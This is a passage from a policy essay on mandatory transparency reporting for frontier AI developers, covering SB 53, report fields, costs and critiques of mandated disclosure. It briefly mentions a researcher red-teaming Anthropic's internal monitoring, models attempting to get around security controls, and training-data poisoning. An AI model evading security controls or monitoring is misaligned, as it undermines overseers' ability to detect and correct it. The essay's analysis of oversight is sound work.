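The last of these does best on the likelihood test. A company that lets AI agents change its training code without review could not truthfully report a high share, but almost any company could produce a respectable list of safeguards. A regulator would learn more from the answer to a related question in the longer list, on how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. A list of the safeguards would have looked the same whether or not those weaknesses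 existed.

Publishing some answers could do harm. If a company revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators, or to outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. When little has changed, the report could mostly confirm the previous one.

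Some people accept that outsiders will find risk reports hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record could later be used against them. This seems too optimistic, since the public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out an important uncertainty without containing a clearly false statement.

A low incident count can reflect weak monitoring. Suppose the models at two companies each try to get around a security control five times in a year. One company reviews nearly all of its logs and reports five incidents. The other reviews almost none and reports zero. A reader who compared only the totals would wrongly trust the second company more. A useful field would also include how much activity the company monitored, what it counted as an incident and how it discovered each one. The regulator should learn of incidents first,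 so that the company can fix a weakness before attackers find out about it. The public should then get an account of what happened, because other companies may have the same weakness.

A list of changes since the last version helps a regulator decide which tests to repeat. STREAM asks companies whether they tested the released model or an earlier version and, if earlier, how much the two differ in ability. Otherwise, a company could publish accurate results for a weaker model than the one its customers use.

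The public rarely needs an exact figure for computing power. A range is enough to show which legal duties apply, and a regulator can check it against the developer's own records or a cloud provider's bills. One important question about training data is whether it included the test questions. An auditor could search the data for them. Evaluators without access to the data can keep some questions secret, as ISED suggests. If a model gets 90% on the published questions and 70% on secret ones of similar difficulty, its training data probably included the published ones.

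### What makes a record usable

Readers may be unable to use even a good answer if they cannot tell which system it describes. Das and Guha looked for systems listed in both national registers and international collections. They reviewed 490 possible matches by hand and accepted 81. Britain's register held 133 records and a European collection held 135 about Britain, but only six matched. The two sources may cover different systems, or they may list the same systems under different names. Names for AI models are also inconsistent, and Reuel and colleagues had to link labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

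A persistent identifier, a code that stays with a system when its name or owner changes, would remove most of this work. Das and Guha would include it in a small set of common fields, along with the responsible organisation, the system's stage and the date of the last update. Each government could then add groups of fields on subjects such as risk, evaluation and appeals.

Registers also need to keep old answers, which the American inventory overwrites. The German proposal that Peljto and colleagues used would date and store every version of a record. Ideally, each version would show both when the system changed and when the register did. If an agency replaced its fraud model in March and updated the record in September, readers would know that the record had been wrong for six months. The auditors could not establish whether either German platform keeps such a history.

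Blank fields should come with an explanation, as some users of the Dutch register suggested. A survey of 34 registers in the European Union, which Peljto and colleagues cite, recommended the same. STREAM has a stricter rule. A company can leave out sensitive information without losing marks if it shows the information to an independent body and prints that body's statement about it in the report.

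Schema designers should know who will read each answer. Evaluation Cards presents the same data in two ways. Researchers see which test settings are missing, while policymakers see the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted plain conclusions because they had little time, and one thought the cards saved a lot of time. The team has not yet tested systematically whether people make better decisions with the cards.

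For the most important fields, a register could name a reader who must respond. For example, a city's audit office could receive the error rates of the city's welfare tools each year and have to report on the tools with the highest rates. If the designers cannot think of anyone who would act differently after reading an answer, they should drop the field so that officials don't have to fill it in.

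## Arguments for and against compulsory frontier reporting

Regulators who agree on the right fields must still decide whether to make frontier developers fill them in. Companies are divided on this. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, alongside labour and AI safety groups. Two business groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it, and three others wanted amendments. OpenAI had also opposed the bill, but in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory rules and listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported".

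### Reasons for a legal duty

Companies can stop publishing voluntary reports whenever they like. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic argued that a law would ensure disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". Companies do withdraw information. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI had explained how its staff and software detected misuse of GPT-4, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. For o3, the closest OpenAI came was little more than a statement that the model can refuse to make an image that might break the rules.

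SB 53 would not have prevented that change, because it does not require companies to explain how they enforce their rules for users. It also lets a company weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. For one small Anthropic revision, the redline showed all five material changes, but the changelog and version history did not clearly identify two of them.

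A second reason to make reporting compulsory is that readers cannot easily compare reports in different formats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how reports on outside audits vary between developers, auditors and even individual audits. Many system cards mention outside evaluators without explaining the evaluators' methods. The California Legislature gave inconsistent reporting as a reason for SB 53.

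But companies can adopt a common format without a law. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers to Stanford's transparency index became more uniform in 2025, and attributed this to the sample answers they had supplied. However, the index was voluntary, and most companies declined to submit a report. SB 53, by contrast, requires companies to report but gives them no standard form.

Supporters also argue that voluntary reporting penalises careful companies. A developer that publishes a worrying test result may lose customers or face a lawsuit, while a competitor that never ran the test avoids both risks. A California Senate press release from Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, describes the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

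One argument for compulsory reporting assumes that the disadvantages of openness deter companies from disclosing, and this seems true of some. IBM and Writer earned every point for disclosure about computing power in the 2025 index, while Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies have a real choice about how open to be. But IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, so their example does not show that OpenAI could be equally open with no greater disadvantage.

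*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that a legal duty could get developers to disclose information about their training data despite their fear of copyright claims. California's AB 2013, which imposes such a duty, is a discouraging test of this idea. It left the risk of copyright lawsuits in place, and developers mostly published vague summaries.

### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection

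The best-known case against compulsory disclosure, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), predates frontier AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred laws in California, Illinois and Michigan that require one party to give another a standard set of facts, as a lender must do for a borrower. They reviewed studies of whether such laws work and concluded that the laws usually fail. Disclosure is useless unless lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them honestly, and readers find, understand and use them.

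Simpler forms do not solve the problem, as *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) explains using the example of mortgages. An American regulator designed a clearer loan form that did well in tests. But a mortgage borrower receives at least 50 forms, easily totaling more than 100 pages. Each new form takes attention away from the others, and no agency has the authority to shorten the whole set.

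These findings are mostly about ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision. The main readers of frontier reports are regulators, evaluators and researchers, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. But experts can still have too much to read, and the specialists who searched public documents for the 2025 index missed a good deal.

Ben-Shahar also argues that expert intermediaries do not need mandated disclosure to do their work. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this, because METR obtained its evidence by agreement. Other cases contradict it. Kim and Lyon could expose misleading climate reports only because a separate law made utilities report their fuel use, and even professional investors learned something new from the first Toxics Release Inventory. Outsiders often need a disclosure law when a company has not invited them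 in, though invited evaluators may not.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that very simple information can work, citing restaurant grades in Los Angeles, though later research has undermined the claim that those grades kept people out of hospital. A reviewer of their later book objected in The Regulatory Review, an online magazine, that they ignore many cases where compulsory disclosure seems to work. The federal greenhouse gas programme is a good candidate, since it seems to have reduced reported emissions without consumers having to read anything.

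### Formats that age

Anthropic wants a legal duty to report, but not a detailed one. In 2025 it warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing models "become outdated within months". The virology test that OpenAI used for o3 supports this, because a law that specified the test's original format would have kept that weaker version in use.

Some fields in a report go out of date much more slowly than others. Whatever the test, readers will need to know which version of a model the company tested, how many trials there were and who ran them. Clinical trial registers have asked for a main outcome for two decades, although medicine has changed a great deal in that time. Frequent changes to a format also make reports harder to compare, as researchers found with three years of the American federal inventory. A law could require the slow-changing facts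 and let an agency update the rest, as New York's new office may do.

Another danger, according to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, is that a form keeps growing. Lawmakers respond to each new problem by adding another item, as they have with food labels. A frontier report could grow the same way after every incident, until the important results were hard to find.

### Whether the law makes reports less candid

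If the threat of fines and lawsuits makes companies much more cautious, reports should have become more guarded after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

Zhu's seems to be the only direct comparison, and it covers safety frameworks rather than model reports. The table gives the share of material changes that companies omitted from their explanations or mentioned only in general terms. The figures for each company come from Zhu's counts and exclude revisions that came with a redline or no explanation.

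| Company | Before 2026 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 of 79 (56%) | 58 of 86 (67%) |
| Google DeepMind | 24 of 32 (75%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| OpenAI | 24 of 42 (57%) | no revision |
| Meta, Microsoft and Naver | no revision | 89 of 126 (71%) |
| Total | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |

The overall share rose by seven points, but mostly because different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, it rose only from 61% to 63%, with one company's share rising and the other's falling. Zhu does not claim that the law caused the overall rise. With only eight revisions, the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

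Zhu's figures on the direction of changes also give little support to the fear that companies would weaken their promises. Before 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere, compared with 72% since then. Companies may have made some of the earlier changes because they expected the law, so this comparison is weak evidence too.

Companies show clearer signs of caution in how they divide their documents. OpenAI writes that its older Preparedness Framework, unlike the one it published for the new laws, includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Zhu found that Anthropic had moved commitments on security audits from its voluntary policy into its compliance framework without connecting the two in its explanation. The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic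 has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. However, Anthropic promises in the same document to publish a changelog, which SB 53 does not require.

Nobody appears to have measured whether model reports became fuller or more guarded. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions analyses that found a decline in the quality of reporting on outside audits, but the paper was published in the month the law took effect, so the law is unlikely to explain the decline. Researchers could score the 2026 reports with STREAM, the checklist for biological and chemical tests, and compare them with the three reports from spring 2025 that Reed and colleagues scored. They would have to account for the newer models' greater abilities, which give companies more to report but also more that they may want to withhold.

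### What reporting costs

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane argues that a patchwork of state laws would divert money from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. A national law could burden them too. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that OpenAI already meets every requirement it proposes, while a smaller company might have to set up a department to comply. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that disclosure in general has fixed costs, which weigh most on small competitors. New York City therefore requires calorie counts only from restaurant chains with at least 15 branches.

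There is very little evidence on how large these costs are for AI developers. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of their proposed reports on internal use. They plausibly expect each report to be fairly cheap for a company that already writes model cards and safety arguments, once it has set up the process, but this has not been tested.

Two cases give a rough idea of how much work reporting and checking take. Stanford's researchers gave companies four weeks, or up to six with an extension, to answer the 100 questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Two start-ups, AI21 Labs and Writer, answered them and scored higher than Google, although many of the questions were about facts the companies already knew. Checking takes more work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year, not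 counting Anthropic's own staff time.

Large developers can afford compulsory reporting. Even if a report cost $1 million, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 20% for a company with revenue of $5 million. The objection that reporting is too expensive for small companies is therefore a strong one against a duty that covers everyone, but not against SB 53's main requirements. It could become stronger if lawmakers lowered the threshold or if large developers passed the paperwork on to their suppliers.

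### Attackers and rivals

Developers object to publishing sensitive details partly because of what those details could reveal in combination. Google told Stanford's researchers that the amount of computation might reveal little by itself, but that competitors and attackers could learn much more by combining it with a model's size, architecture and data. It also warned that details of how it acquires training data could help someone poison that data by planting material that corrupts the model.

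The danger of disclosure depends on the level of detail. Google and Anthropic both described in general terms how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think such descriptions weaken security little, if at all. The redactions that SB 53 allows remove much of the remaining danger, but they also let a company withhold the evidence an outsider would most want, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

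### Disclosure in place of limits

Critics who want less disclosure and those who want stricter regulation both worry that a disclosure law can take the place of something better. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers who pass one feel they have dealt with the problem. They also argue that disclosure can weaken other protections. For example, American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term if the company hid it, but once the customer has signed the required form, the company can argue that it hid nothing.

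Another reviewer in The Regulatory Review thought Ben-Shahar and Schneider had mistaken a symptom for the underlying problem, which is society's failure to regulate markets effectively. The reviewer saw disclosure as a "fig leaf" for that failure and no substitute for rules that protect consumers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a similar worry about AI, safetywashing, in which a company looks safe because it publishes information or meets formal measures that do little for actual safety.

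California's experience partly fits this criticism, because a disclosure law, SB 53, passed after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. But Wiener, who wrote both bills, introduced SB 53 after the veto, so it didn't cause the stricter bill to fail, and without it California might have had no frontier law at all. Lawmakers have also gone beyond disclosure. Lehane reports that Illinois now requires independent checks of important disclosures, and that by September 2026 California's legislature had passed a bill setting standards for AI auditors.

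Developers have also begun to call for more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic writes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asks for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI instead proposes that a federal agency should test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but that developers should make the final decision. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

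### Confidential reports, outside checks and thresholds

Several proposals would keep a duty to report but change who receives the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give safety-critical information to governments and other developers, which would then decide how to respond. Independent experts would receive the most important parts and advise both. This would keep dangerous details from the public, and companies might write more frankly, as Anthropic did in the private version of its August risk report. But sharing with other developers conflicts with commercial secrecy, and Anthropic redacted METR's findings to keep them from competitors.

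Confidential reporting also depends on officials who can judge what they receive. Encouragingly, the European AI Office found the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and demanded more. New York City's consumer department, by contrast, missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found at the same companies. The public may be unable to tell whether its regulator can judge the reports. *What Should Be Done*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that it is unclear whether the federal government's planned safety standard for models will be public or any good.

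Outside evaluators could check the reports and publish what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact only narrow kinds of information, and the evaluators would control the text and explain whether the redactions affect their conclusions. The paper acknowledges that such reports take more work and may expose weaknesses, so developers may be less willing to take part voluntarily. Companies with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse, which is an argument for making reporting compulsory.

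The value of an outside check also depends on what the evaluator examines. OpenAI proposes yearly audits of whether a company follows the law and its own framework, which a company with a vague framework could pass easily. Anthropic proposes that an independent evaluator publish a review of the company's tests and risk reports, which could show that a company followed its rules but drew the wrong conclusion. Both plans need enough qualified evaluators who can criticise a developer without risking their access to it, a concern METR has raised.

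Most recent proposals limit the reporting duty to the largest developers. Anthropic suggests covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. According to the legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer cannot avoid the duty by splitting itself up. Power companies partly avoided emissions reporting in a similar way, by shifting output to smaller plants.

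A revenue threshold works only while the greatest dangers come from the largest companies. The legislature wrote that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Lehane also expects models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, to approach today's frontier. If a company with revenue of $100 million trained such a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would require it to publish only basic facts, not the results of any tests for catastrophic risk.
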